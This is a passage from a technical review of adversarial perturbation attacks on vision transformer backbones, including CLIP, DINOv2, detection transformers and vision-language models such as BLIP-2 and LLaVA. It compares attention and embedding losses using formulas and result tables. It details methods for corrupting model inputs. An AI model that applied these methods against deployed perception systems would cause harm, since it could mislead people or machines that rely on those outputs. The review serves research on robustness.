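where h runs over the attention heads and N is the number of tokens. The row r and the column c run over the patch tokens only. For each query, the loss therefore multiplies the clean and attacked weights token by token and adds the products.

If a clean attention row is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its overlap with itself is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. If the attack reverses the row to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the overlap with the clean row falls to 0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.18. Attention has moved from the token that mattered most to the one that mattered least, which is the effect Silva and colleagues want.

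The stated aim is to make the attacked attention orthogonal to the clean attention, which would require an overlap of zero. Softmax makes every weight positive, so the overlap can't be zero. Over a complete row, the overlap is an average of the clean weights, weighted by the attacked ones, so it can't fall below the smallest clean weight. In the example this limit is 0.1, and the attack approaches it by moving nearly all attention to the third token. The angle between the two rows is then about 82 degrees, compared with 71 degrees for the reversed row. In a row of 197 tokens, the smallest weight is at most about 0.005, so the attack can come much closer to a right angle.

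The attention loss has a useful gradient from the start, even though the clean and attacked maps are then identical. The derivative of the overlap with respect to a token's logit is the token's attacked weight times the difference between its clean weight and the current overlap. For the example row, the three derivatives are 0.112, −0.068 and −0.044, so the first step lowers the first logit and raises the other two.

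The loss mostly changes rows that clearly favour some tokens but still give weight to others. If the clean row is perfectly even, every attacked row has the same overlap with it, so the gradient is zero. If the clean row is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the softmax is close to saturation, so the largest derivative is only 0.019.

### What happens to the class token

The sums leave out the class token both as a key and as a query. Because they omit its column, an attack can lower the overlap by moving attention weight from the patch tokens to the class token. Suppose a patch token's attention weights are 0.1 on the class token and 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09 on three patch tokens. The overlap over the three patch columns is 0.437. If the attack raises the class token's weight to 0.9 and shrinks the others in proportion, to 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, the overlap falls to 0.049. Moving weight only among the patch tokens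 could not bring it below 0.081.

An attack could therefore lower the loss by sending attention to the class token while leaving the relative weights of the patch tokens unchanged. This is an inference from the formula. Silva and colleagues don't report how much attention the class token receives after the attack or test a version of the loss that includes its column.

Leaving out the class token's row matters most for CLIP. As *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) explains, CLIP's image embedding is a linear projection of the class token's final output. In the last layer, the class token gathers values according to its own row of attention weights, and no later layer exchanges information between tokens. So changes to the other rows of that layer can't reach the image embedding.

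The attention loss can still damage CLIP's embedding indirectly. To change how patch tokens attend to each other in the last layer, the attack has to change the tokens that enter it, and those tokens also supply the keys and values for the class token. So when the attention loss disrupts retrieval or zero-shot classification, the direct cause is the change in those tokens, not the redirected attention that the loss measures. In segmentation with DINOv2, the redirected attention has a direct effect because the head uses the patch tokens computed from it.

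### The sign of the embedding loss

Silva and colleagues write that they minimise the dot product between the clean and attacked embeddings. Their formula, however, is the distance between the two:

L_emb = ‖E − E′‖₂

As printed, the attack minimises the attention loss plus this distance multiplied by a positive factor. Minimising the distance would pull the attacked embedding towards the clean one, so an attack that used only this term would do best to leave the picture unchanged. But the embedding-only attack succeeded on 97.9% of pictures against ViT-B/16, so the experiments can't have used the objective as printed.

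Putting a minus sign in front of the distance or replacing the distance with the dot product would correct the formula, but the two corrections produce different attacks. For example, if the clean embedding is (1, 0), moving it to (3, 0) only lengthens it and leaves its cosine similarity with any caption unchanged, while moving it to (−1, 0) reverses its direction. Both moves cover a distance of 2, so maximising distance does not favour the useful one. The dot product with the clean embedding rises from 1 to 3 for the first move and falls to −1 for the second, so minimising it would avoid mere lengthening. The difference disappears if the code first scales both embeddings to length 1, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the dot product.

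The attack's starting point is also unclear. On the clean picture, the distance is zero and its gradient is undefined, so the attack must start from a small random displacement, which the published method doesn't mention. With the dot product of unscaled embeddings, the attack could start from the clean picture, because the gradient with respect to the attacked embedding is the clean embedding.

Anyone who repeats the attack should take the sign and the starting point from the code linked in Silva and colleagues' abstract, not from the formulas. They should also check what E contains, because Silva and colleagues take it from "layer l" of the encoder without specifying whether it includes the class token, the patch tokens or both. A loss on the class token alone would disturb the patch tokens only indirectly, which could make the embedding attack look weak on segmentation and depth estimation.

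### Keeping the two losses in balance

The two losses can differ greatly in size. On ViT-B/16, with 12 attention heads and 196 patch tokens, the attention loss is about 0.0003 when every token receives equal attention, because the formula divides by 196². The distance between two embeddings may be thousands of times larger. Silva and colleagues therefore compute a new factor β at every iteration:

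L_comb = L_atn + β L_emb, with β = |L_atn / L_emb|

If the attention loss is 0.0003 and the embedding loss is 6, then β is 0.00005 and each term contributes 0.0003. The absolute value would be unnecessary if both losses were always positive, so its presence suggests that the embedding loss in the experiments could be negative, as it would be with a minus sign or a dot product.

The code has to treat β as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the gradient also passed through β, the term β L_emb would always equal L_atn, and the embedding would have no influence on the attack. With a minus sign in front of the distance, the two terms would cancel and leave no gradient.

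With β fixed and the sign corrected, a 1% fall in the attention overlap counts as much as a 1% rise in the distance between the embeddings. The embedding loss has the most influence at the beginning because, just after a small random start, the distance is close to zero and β is very large. As the distance grows, β shrinks and the attention loss gains influence.

### Classification and retrieval

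Silva and colleagues tested the attack in six settings, with different backbones and two budgets.

| Task | Backbone attacked | Pictures | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 | ImageNetV2 | 2/255 |
| Retrieval between images and text | CLIP ViT-B/16 | COCO, Flickr30K | 2/255 |
| Zero-shot classification | CLIP ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1,000 from ImageNet | 8/255 |
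| Captioning with BLIP-2 | CLIP ViT-L | 1,000 from COCO and Flickr30K | 8/255 |
| Segmentation | DINOv2 ViT-S/14, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | ADE20K | 8/255 |
| Depth estimation | DINOv2 ViT-S/14, DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | NYU-Depth v2 | 8/255 |

For ordinary classification, they compared their three losses with PGD on the classifier's output. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent, on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes.

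| Model | PGD with labels | Attention loss | Embedding loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 99.9 | 86.4 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 100 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 99.8 | 83.5 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The combined attack came within three percentage points of PGD on every model, so not knowing the label weakened the attack only slightly. Nearly all of its effect came from the embedding loss, since adding the attention loss raised the success rate by less than one point.

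Silva and colleagues don't give the models' clean accuracy in this test, so the table doesn't show how many errors the attack caused. If a model already misclassified 30% of the clean pictures and the success rate counted those too, a rate of 86.4% would mean the attack changed about 81% of the correct answers. The uncertainty matters less for rates close to 100%.

At the larger budget of 8/255, zero-shot classification collapsed under almost any iterative attack. The attention loss left CLIP with 1.0% accuracy on ViT-B/16 and 1.2% on ViT-B/32. The embedding loss left 0.1% on both (one image in 1,000), and the combined loss left 0%. Three established white-box attacks that also used the text reached 0% too. A single-step attack left 6.7% and 10.2%, respectively, while attacks without access to the weights left more than 40%. These results confirm that an attacker does not need the class names,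 but the budget is too large to tell which of the three losses is best.

They differ more clearly in retrieval at 2/255. Silva and colleagues compared their attack with two others designed for models that connect images and text. The Set-level Guidance Attack (SGA) lowers the similarity between each picture and its captions, while Co-Attack moves embeddings away from those of the original inputs. Each can change the pictures alone or the pictures and the text. The table gives percentage success rates at R@10 for CLIP ViT-B/16.

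| Attack | Finding captions, COCO | Finding captions, Flickr30K | Finding pictures, COCO | Finding pictures, Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, pictures and text | 98.89 | 95.73 | 98.88 | 96.16 |
| SGA, pictures only | 91.17 | 83.64 | 91.86 | 85.98 |
| Co-Attack, pictures only | 86.52 | 72.05 | 88.55 | 78.67 |
| Attention loss | 91.33 | 74.80 | 87.26 | 72.20 |
| Embedding loss | 99.29 | 97.36 | 98.21 | 95.81 |
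| Combined | 99.29 | 97.66 | 98.11 | 96.16 |

The combined attack beat both rivals when those rivals could change only the images. It also did better than the joint version of SGA at pushing the correct captions out of the top ten, though joint SGA was slightly ahead or level when captions were used to find images. Again, the embedding loss accounted for nearly all of the effect. Adding the attention loss changed the success rate by −0.12 to +0.52 points across R@1, R@5 and R@10. The attention loss alone was weaker than image-only SGA on 11 of the 12 measures.

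An attack that never sees the captions does better than one that uses them, but this may be partly because it was given more computation. Silva and colleagues ran their own attack for 250 iterations but don't report how many the rivals received, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the losses themselves than the gap suggests.

The results for finding pictures also assume a powerful attacker, because Silva and colleagues altered every picture in the gallery. Someone who uploads a few altered pictures to a large collection could probably make those pictures hard to find, since their embeddings would no longer match their captions, but the rest of the collection would remain searchable. The results for finding captions don't depend on this assumption, because each search starts from one attacked picture.

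### Captioning

BLIP-2 is a captioning model that joins an image encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. *BLIP-2* (2023) freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the connecting network. The language model therefore depends on features from an encoder it cannot correct.

Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP's ViT-L and gave the altered images to BLIP-2. They scored the resulting captions with CIDEr, BLEU-1 (which measures single-word overlap) and SPICE (which compares the objects and relations mentioned).

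| Attack | COCO BLEU-1 | COCO SPICE | COCO CIDEr | Flickr30K CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.226 | 1.291 | 0.674 |
| Co-Attack | 0.665 | 0.179 | 0.981 | 0.520 |
| SGA | 0.664 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.418 |
| Attention loss | 0.402 | 0.026 | 0.079 | 0.035 |
| Embedding loss | 0.482 | 0.059 | 0.194 | 0.136 |
| Combined | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.033 |

BLEU-1 fell by only about half because unrelated captions still share words such as "a" and "of". SPICE and CIDEr, which depend more on a caption's content, fell by around 90% or more under the combined attack. Here the attention loss did more damage than the embedding loss, and combining the two did little more than the attention loss alone.

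The example captions show the same contrast. The clean pictures included a pizza, a person on skis and two girls holding doughnuts to their eyes. After the attention attack, BLIP-2 described a bunch of grapes in a glass of water and a painting of a woman with a flower in her hair. One caption repeated "black and white image" until it broke off. After SGA, the captions were still mostly about the subject and mentioned skis, a doughnut or a plate of food.

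This may not have been a white-box attack. One footnote by Silva and colleagues names a BLIP-2 variant with a ViT-L encoder, but another links to a general BLIP-2 checkpoint on Hugging Face. According to *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), BLIP-2 produces features of length 1,408, whereas the tokens in CLIP's ViT-L have length 1,024, so the linked checkpoint probably contains a different encoder.

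Silva and colleagues more likely ran the ViT-L variant of BLIP-2, which uses the network they had attacked, than the linked checkpoint, which uses an encoder that the perturbations were not optimised for. In a separate retrieval test, their perturbations had little effect on other models. The captioning result is therefore weak evidence that the attack works without the target's weights.

The caption results also contain a probable misprint. They list a BLEU-1 score of 0.03598 for the combined attack on Flickr30K, below the BLEU-2 score of 0.1640 in the same row. BLEU-2 also requires pairs of words to match, so it should be lower than BLEU-1. The intended BLEU-1 value is almost certainly 0.3598.

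### Segmentation and depth estimation

The rival attacks on segmentation and depth estimation, SegPGD and DepthPGD, require access to the task head because they apply PGD to its predictions. Silva and colleagues take both attacks from *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024), which tested DINO and DINOv2 with a linear head for each task. The table gives mIoU for segmentation and RMSE for depth estimation.

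| Attack | mIoU, ViT-S/14 | mIoU, ViT-B/14 | RMSE, ViT-S/14 | RMSE, ViT-B/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.450 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| SegPGD or DepthPGD | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2.60 | 2.74 |
| Attention loss | 0.008 | 0.010 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Embedding loss | 0.026 | 0.044 | 1.44 | 1.07 |
| Combined | 0.008 | 0.009 | 1.46 | 1.34 |

Segmentation failed almost completely under every attack. Silva and colleagues present 0.008 as a slight improvement on SegPGD's 0.010, but this difference is too small to rank the attacks. When nearly every pixel is already misclassified, a stronger attack can do almost no further damage. A test at a smaller budget would show whether knowing the segmentation head helps the attacker.

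Depth estimation does show such an advantage. On the relative-efficiency scale of Pulfer and colleagues, where 100% means as much damage as the task-specific attack, the attention loss reaches 48% on ViT-S/14 and 39% on ViT-B/14, compared with 45% and 27% for the embedding loss. Adding the embedding loss to the attention loss slightly reduced the damage on both backbones.

Much of the difference between the tasks probably comes from the two measures. mIoU can't fall below zero, but RMSE keeps rising as the predicted distances move further from the true ones. DepthPGD can search for features that the head converts into extreme distances. An attack on the backbone alone produces wrong distances without aiming for the largest error, and it uses part of its perturbation budget on changes that don't affect the head's output. Even so, it roughly tripled the error on both backbones, which would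 be serious for a robot that uses the estimates to avoid obstacles.

Silva and colleagues attribute the attention loss's relative success on captioning, segmentation and depth to the spatial detail these tasks need. They tested segmentation and depth on two backbones of the same family, and do not report repeated runs or the effect of random noise of the same size. The larger gaps, such as 1.35 against 1.07 for depth on ViT-B/14, are more convincing than the gap of 0.06 on ViT-S/14.

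### One picture for several tasks

Silva and colleagues state that a single attack is enough for all tasks that share a backbone. The design supports this claim because the loss does not depend on the task. An attacker would compute the perturbation for an image in the same way whether the image later went to a segmentation head or a depth head.

The experiments, however, never test the same attacked picture on several tasks. The classification and retrieval tests both use the ViT-B/16 architecture, but the classifier and CLIP's image encoder have different weights. Retrieval and zero-shot classification use the same CLIP model, but on different pictures and with different budgets, 2/255 for retrieval and 8/255 for zero-shot classification. Segmentation and depth estimation come closest because they use the same two DINOv2 backbones and the same budget, but their pictures come from separate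 datasets.

Pulfer and colleagues showed that one attacked picture of a horse misled both classification and segmentation on DINOv2 ViT-S. Their attack and the one by Silva and colleagues appeared at the same event in June 2025 (Computer Vision Foundation, *The 5th Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*, 2025). The two groups used different methods and found at about the same time that damage to a backbone carries over to its tasks.

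Attacks on the backbone alone predate Silva and colleagues' work. The 2024 benchmark that supplied SegPGD and DepthPGD also includes EmbedAttack, which applies PGD directly to the embedding. In *As firm as their foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues used the openly available CLIP model to attack systems built on it by disturbing the representations of image patches. Silva and colleagues include neither method in their result tables. The only other task-agnostic method they test with an image-specific perturbation is their own embedding loss, so their experiments don't show whether the combined attack is stronger than these earlier ones.

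## Which changes to the attention map do the damage?

The attention loss used by Silva and colleagues falls whenever the attacked attention weights stop overlapping with the clean ones, whether attention spreads evenly over the picture, moves to the wrong objects or settles on a single token. Jayasundara and colleagues tested four such changes separately on detection transformers, with the same pictures, budget and number of steps for each. Theirs is the most controlled comparison of different disruptions, but it doesn't show how much of the damage comes from attention itself.

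### Driving the logits towards a chosen pattern

DETR's transformer encoder has six attention layers, and the attack normally targets the last of them:

1. Run the clean picture through the detector and keep the detections with a confidence above 0.5. The tokens located inside the predicted boxes are the object tokens.
2. Store the attention logits of every object token, one row per attention head, and compute a corrupted version of each row. These targets stay fixed.
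3. Add random noise within the budget to the picture. Compute the mean squared difference between the current logits and the targets, averaged over keys, object tokens and attention heads.
4. Take ten PGD steps of 2/255 each to lower this difference, within a budget of 8/255.

The attack uses the detector's output only to choose the object tokens. The loss has no term for boxes or classes, so making the detector miss an object doesn't directly lower the loss.

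### The four targets on one row

Suppose an object token has the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 for four keys. The table shows the logits and softmax weights that each rule produces.

| Target | Rule | Logits | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean row | None | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83, 0.11, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Dispersion | Set every logit to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Re-ranking | Subtract each logit from the largest one | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.24, 0.66 |
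| Permutation | Shuffle the logits at random | 1, 0, 4, 2 (for example) | 0.04, 0.02, 0.83, 0.11 |
| Peak-suppression | Give the lowest key the largest logit and all others the smallest | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 |

Dispersion gives every object token the unweighted average of all values, so tokens on a dog and on a car get the same information from the rest of the image. Permutation keeps the attention weights in each row but assigns them to unrelated keys. Re-ranking and peak-suppression move most of the weight to keys that previously received little.

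The four targets overlap in their effects. In this example, each reduces the first key's weight from 0.83 to 0.25 or less. Re-ranking also comes close to dispersion when one key dominates a long row. If one logit is 10 and hundreds of others are 0, re-ranking changes the 10 to 0 and the 0s to 10, which spreads attention evenly over every key except the one that originally dominated.

The loss also depends on more than the attention pattern. Adding the same number to every logit in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so four logits of 5 give the same even weights as four zeros, but their mean squared difference from the dispersion target of zero is 25. To bring all the logits to zero, the attack has to make the queries and keys short or turn them nearly at right angles to each other. That may change the underlying tokens more than even attention would require.

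### Results on two detectors

Jayasundara and colleagues attacked DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) and the DINO detector with a Swin-L backbone, a large vision transformer. The DINO detector is a newer detection transformer, unrelated to the self-supervised DINO and DINOv2 backbones. Its transformer encoder uses deformable attention, so the four rules act on the scores of the few points each query attends to. The table gives mAP on COCO, with the targets in order of increasing damage to DETR.

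| Change to the picture | DETR-R50 | DINO detector, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Random noise | 39.9 | 56.2 |
| Permutation | 2.58 | 9.22 |
| Peak-suppression | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Re-ranking | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Dispersion | 0.97 | 4.73 |

Every target removed more than 90% of DETR's mAP and more than 80% of the DINO detector's. Random noise with the same budget lowered mAP by only 2.2 points on DETR and 0.6 on DINO, so the size of the perturbation alone can't explain the collapse. The choice of target mattered little on DETR, where every result was close to zero. It mattered more on DINO, where mAP was over six times higher after permutation than after re-ranking.

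The permutation target did the least damage on both detectors, perhaps because the attack can't fully reach it. DETR's attention heads use queries and keys of length 32, so all the rows in a table of logits are mixtures of the same 32 rows. A table of zeros fits that form, but hundreds of independently shuffled rows generally don't. This explanation doesn't apply to deformable attention, which computes its scores without comparing queries and keys. Jayasundara and colleagues don't report how close the logits came to any target, so a target could have done little damage because the pattern is harmless or because the attack failed to produce it.

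They also applied dispersion to each of DETR's encoder layers in turn:

| Layer attacked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the last layer's result to its position directly before the decoder. Attacking all six layers together didn't improve the attack further. The first layer's result shows how much damage the attack can do before attention has any role. That layer's logits depend only on the backbone's features and on position vectors that the attacker can't change, so the attack could reduce the loss only by changing the backbone's features. The whole encoder then worked from those altered features.

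### AFOG and the loss on detections

The closest rival method attacks the detector's predictions instead. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, AFOG (Attention-Focused Offensive Gradient). Its loss combines errors in the boxes and the class labels. When no correct labels are available, AFOG uses the detector's predictions on the clean picture in their place.

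The "attention" in the name refers to a map that belongs to the attack, not to the model. AFOG multiplies the perturbation by this map pixel by pixel:

x_adv = clip(x + A ⊙ P)

Here x is the clean picture, P the perturbation, A the map and ⊙ multiplication of matching entries. The map starts at 1 everywhere, and each step updates both A and P to increase the detection error. This lets the map strengthen the perturbation in sensitive areas and weaken it elsewhere, within the same overall limit. Adding the map improved the attack's result by 15.1% on average.

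AFOG changed the model's own attention as a by-product. In one example, a point on an elephant initially attended to the rest of the animal in DETR's last encoder layer, but by the eighth step it no longer did. In two examples where AFOG failed, the attention maps kept their structure and the detector still found the main object. These examples fit the idea that broken attention causes missed objects, but badly altered features would produce both the broken attention and the missed objects.

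Jayasundara and colleagues compared dispersion with AFOG on eight detectors, using AFOG's published scores. They left out AFOG-V, a variant that Yahn and colleagues designed to make all detections vanish. AFOG-V uses the same kind of loss as AFOG but treats an empty picture as the correct answer. The table also includes AFOG-V's scores.

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
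| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| DINO detector, R50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| DINO detector, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO detector, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| DINO detector, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| DINO detector, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| DINO detector, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion did more damage than standard AFOG on seven detectors and slightly less on ConvNeXt. AFOG-V did more damage than dispersion on all six versions of the DINO detector. Re-ranking was even stronger on Swin-L, at 1.44, but Jayasundara and colleagues don't report it for the other backbones.

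The advantage on DETR is more convincing. Even with a quarter of the budget, or with half as many steps, the attention attack did more damage than AFOG at full strength. The two groups' comparison with Attention-Fool is less useful because the 21.0 mAP they list for it on DETR-R50 comes from the patch test by Lovisotto and colleagues, which used 100 images and started from a clean score of 53.0.

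### What the attack on logits proves

Jayasundara and colleagues show that an attacker can make a detector fail by optimising its attention logits. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that the weakness lies in the attention itself. As in CLIP's last layer, an attack can change the logits only by changing the tokens that enter the layer. Those tokens also supply the values and continue through the residual connection, so the attack disturbs more than attention, even if its loss measures only the logits.

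In deformable attention, the targets change only the proportions in which a query combines its points, not where those points are. A perfectly re-ranked query would still read from the same places, whereas the patch attack by Alam and colleagues directly redirected the reading positions. New proportions alone seem unlikely to reduce mAP from 56.8 to 1.44. The DINO detector also computes the positions from the query features, so the re-ranking attack may have moved them as a side effect. It may also have damaged the features found there.

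A direct test would give the detector a clean picture and replace the attention logits in one layer with the corrupted ones. The features entering that layer would be unchanged, so any loss of accuracy would come from the new attention pattern. Jayasundara and colleagues report no such test. Random noise is not a substitute, because it isn't optimised against anything. A more informative comparison would be an attack optimised to push the backbone's features towards an equally arbitrary target.

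Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, came closer by damaging trained detectors while leaving the pictures clean. They set random groups of weights to zero in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. Removing half of these weights throughout the encoder lowered DETR's box-position score by 39 points from 70.4 and its class-label score by 29 points from 85.2. But removing 30% in only one encoder layer changed the class-label score by about one point at most.

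Deformable DETR lost about half as much accuracy as DETR when Hütten and colleagues damaged its encoder, and the DINO detector was the most resilient of the three overall. Yet attacks on the DINO detector's attention removed most of its accuracy, which suggests that they did more than disable the attention mechanism. The comparison is approximate because Hütten and colleagues also damaged the values and used different measures of accuracy. Removing random weights is also less severe than steering every object token towards a harmful pattern.

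*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) had already shown that DETR can work without encoder attention if it is trained that way from the start. Removing all the encoder layers before training lowered average precision by 3.9 points, and by 6.0 points on large objects. The fall of about 41 points under attack is therefore far larger than what encoder attention normally adds. A decoder trained on the encoder's output may fail when that output changes, but the cause would then be unfamiliar features rather than missing context.

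The low scores on detection transformers don't by themselves show that disrupted attention is the cause. AFOG's faint perturbations also cause near-total failure in convolutional detectors, which have no transformer encoder whose attention could collapse. On a different dataset, AFOG reduced the mAP of YOLOv3, SSD-300 and Faster R-CNN from between 67 and 83 to between 0.5 and 2.4.

### Suppressing attention to one region

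An attack can hide one object instead of disrupting the whole picture. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack, designed to protect privacy. It alters a photograph so that a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, no longer reports what is in a chosen region.

The attention loss adds up the weights that all tokens, including the class token, give to the tokens in that region:

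L_A = Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i Σ_{j in region} A_ij

The sums run over the first layers of the image encoder, their attention heads h, all queries i and the keys j inside the region. Minimising this loss reduces attention to the region, the opposite of Patch-Fool, which draws attention to one square. The attack also minimises a second loss, the sum of the lengths of the value vectors in the region, so that its tokens contribute less even when others attend to them. The attack runs for at most 1,500 steps and stops once the model no longer detects the object.

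The test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the models had correctly detected the object before the attack. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, while InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 use EVA-CLIP, a similar encoder. The table gives the percentage of objects that each model still detected.

| Model | Layers attacked | Attention only | Values only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | First | 7.0 | 58.3 | 1.7 |
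| InstructBLIP | First 24 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| BLIP-2 | First 24 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

Attacking attention worked better on LLaVA, while attacking values worked better on the other two models. On InstructBLIP, adding the attention loss to the value loss made almost no difference. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suspect that the values supply larger gradients because the attention loss passes through the softmax. The comparison can't separate the effect of the encoder from that of depth, because the attack on LLaVA used one layer and the attacks on the other two used 24.

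Depth matters because a token gradually stops representing a single square of the image. In BLIP-2's encoder, tokens attend mostly to themselves and their neighbours until about layer 24, after which this pattern disappears. Suppressing a region's original tokens no longer hides it once information about it has spread to other tokens. When the combined attack covered 32 layers instead of 24, detection rose from 6.1% to 65.4% on BLIP-2 and from 10.5% to 79.1% on InstructBLIP.

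These attacks had no perturbation budget, and the changes were often visible on flat surfaces. With a budget of 20/255, BLIP-2 still detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%. The hidden regions also covered more than 60% of the image on average, which makes it hard to judge how well the attack preserved the rest.

### Evidence from CLIP

None of the published results in this comparison apply the four corruption targets to CLIP. Jayasundara and colleagues tested them only on the attention that a detector adds after its backbone, even when the backbone was a vision transformer such as EVA. Applying them to CLIP would require another way to choose which rows to corrupt, because CLIP doesn't predict boxes. The tests on CLIP and EVA-CLIP instead reduce the overlap with clean attention, suppress one region, or push the attention weights away from their clean values in any direction.

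Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, used the last approach to compare layers. They optimised one perturbation with a budget of 16/255 for all pictures, and measured how often it changed a model's answer about the main object. On LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, attacking the attention weights succeeded on 65.8% of pictures in the early layers, 88.3% in the middle layers and 29.7% in the late layers. On InstructBLIP, the figures were 45.1%, 67.5% and 20.4%. Attacking the values in the middle layers succeeded more often, on about 94% of pictures for both models.

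The last layers were thus the least effective place to attack CLIP's attention, whereas DETR's final encoder layer was the most effective. Attacking every layer at once also did badly on LLaVA-1.5, at 31.0%, though on DETR it worked almost as well as attacking the best single layer. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the models alone. The CLIP attack used one perturbation for all pictures, the DETR attack used a separate one for each, and their losses and budgets differed. Silva and colleagues, who also optimised a separate perturbation for each picture, found that attacking the last layer worked slightly better than attacking earlier ones.

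## Is attention the weak point, or the features it produces?

When an attack disrupts both attention and features, either could be causing the errors. This matters for defence because protecting attention would achieve little if the damage came through the features. Silva and colleagues argue that attacking embeddings works better on "semantic" tasks such as classification and retrieval, which depend on the overall representation of the image, while attacking attention works better on "fine-grained" tasks such as captioning, segmentation and depth estimation.

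Their results fit this division, but the two losses may also act on different tokens. The attention loss covers only patch tokens, while the embedding loss may act mainly on a single vector that summarises the image. In that case, the results could reflect a difference between patch features and whole-image features, and attention might have no special role. Attacking only the features, one kind of token at a time, can help separate these explanations.

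### An attack on features alone

Pulfer and colleagues use no attention loss. Their attack works as follows:

1. Pass a set of training pictures through the backbone and average their features to obtain a mean vector μ.
2. Subtract μ from the features of the clean picture and store the result.
3. Pass the current version of the picture through the backbone, subtract μ again, and compute the cosine similarity with the stored features.
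4. Change the pixels by one PGD step to lower this similarity, then return to step 3, for 50 steps in all.

With z₀ for the clean features and z for the current ones, the loss is

L = cos(z − μ, z₀ − μ)

The features can be the class token, the patch tokens or both.

Subtracting the mean, or centring, matters when all features share a large offset. Suppose the mean μ is (10, 0), the clean features are (11, 1) and the attacked features are (11, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so the attack appears to have changed almost nothing. After centring, they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.

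Centring helped the attack only a little. Pulfer and colleagues tested it on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes. It lowered accuracy under attack from 0.4% to 0.2% on DINOv2 ViT-B. The largest gain was on a masked autoencoder, a backbone that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, where accuracy fell from 9.2% to 6.2%. An attacker without training pictures could therefore skip centring and lose little effectiveness.

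### Classification and segmentation on one backbone

The main test used PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and perturbations with a PSNR of 40 dB. The table gives classification accuracy and mIoU, both from 0 to 100. The last two rows show task-specific attacks.

| Target of the attack | Accuracy, DINOv2 ViT-S | mIoU, DINOv2 ViT-S | Accuracy, DINOv2 ViT-B | mIoU, DINOv2 ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
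| None | 96.3 | 81.4 | 97.0 | 80.8 |
| Class token | 7.9 | 19.2 | 11.8 | 23.5 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 | 13.3 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| Classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 14.1 |
| Segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 | 43.9 | 8.9 |

The patch-token attack nearly matched each task-specific attack on its own task. On ViT-B, it damaged segmentation slightly more than the segmentation-specific attack did. The small gap on ViT-S is uncertain because Pulfer and colleagues report 9.2 mIoU for the segmentation-specific attack in one place and 11.8 in another, apparently for the same setting. Whichever figure is correct, an attacker can ruin a fine-grained task without using a loss function that targets attention.

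The task-specific attacks transferred unevenly between tasks. The attack on the segmentation head left classification accuracy above 40%, but the attack on the classification head removed most of the segmentation score. On ViT-B, it reduced the segmentation score more than the class-token attack did.

In their example pictures, Pulfer and colleagues observed that attacks on classification often left the predicted outlines of objects nearly unchanged and altered only the class. If a correctly outlined bus were labelled as a train, its whole area would count as an error. Mistakes about what the picture contains can therefore be enough to make mIoU collapse, so a collapse doesn't prove that an attack has destroyed spatial relations.

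The segmentation head may also receive whole-image information directly. In experiments across backbones, Pulfer and colleagues attached the class token to every patch token before the head made its predictions. If the head in the PASCAL VOC test had the same design, an attack on the class token would have changed the head's input at every position.

### Retrieval and CLIP

The same method disrupted tasks that Silva and colleagues call semantic. In a retrieval test with images of Oxford buildings, the attacked images again had a PSNR of 40 dB. The table gives mAP before and after the attack at three difficulty levels.

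| DINOv2 backbone | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 82.1 → 0.6 | 67.3 → 1.1 | 41.4 → 0.5 |
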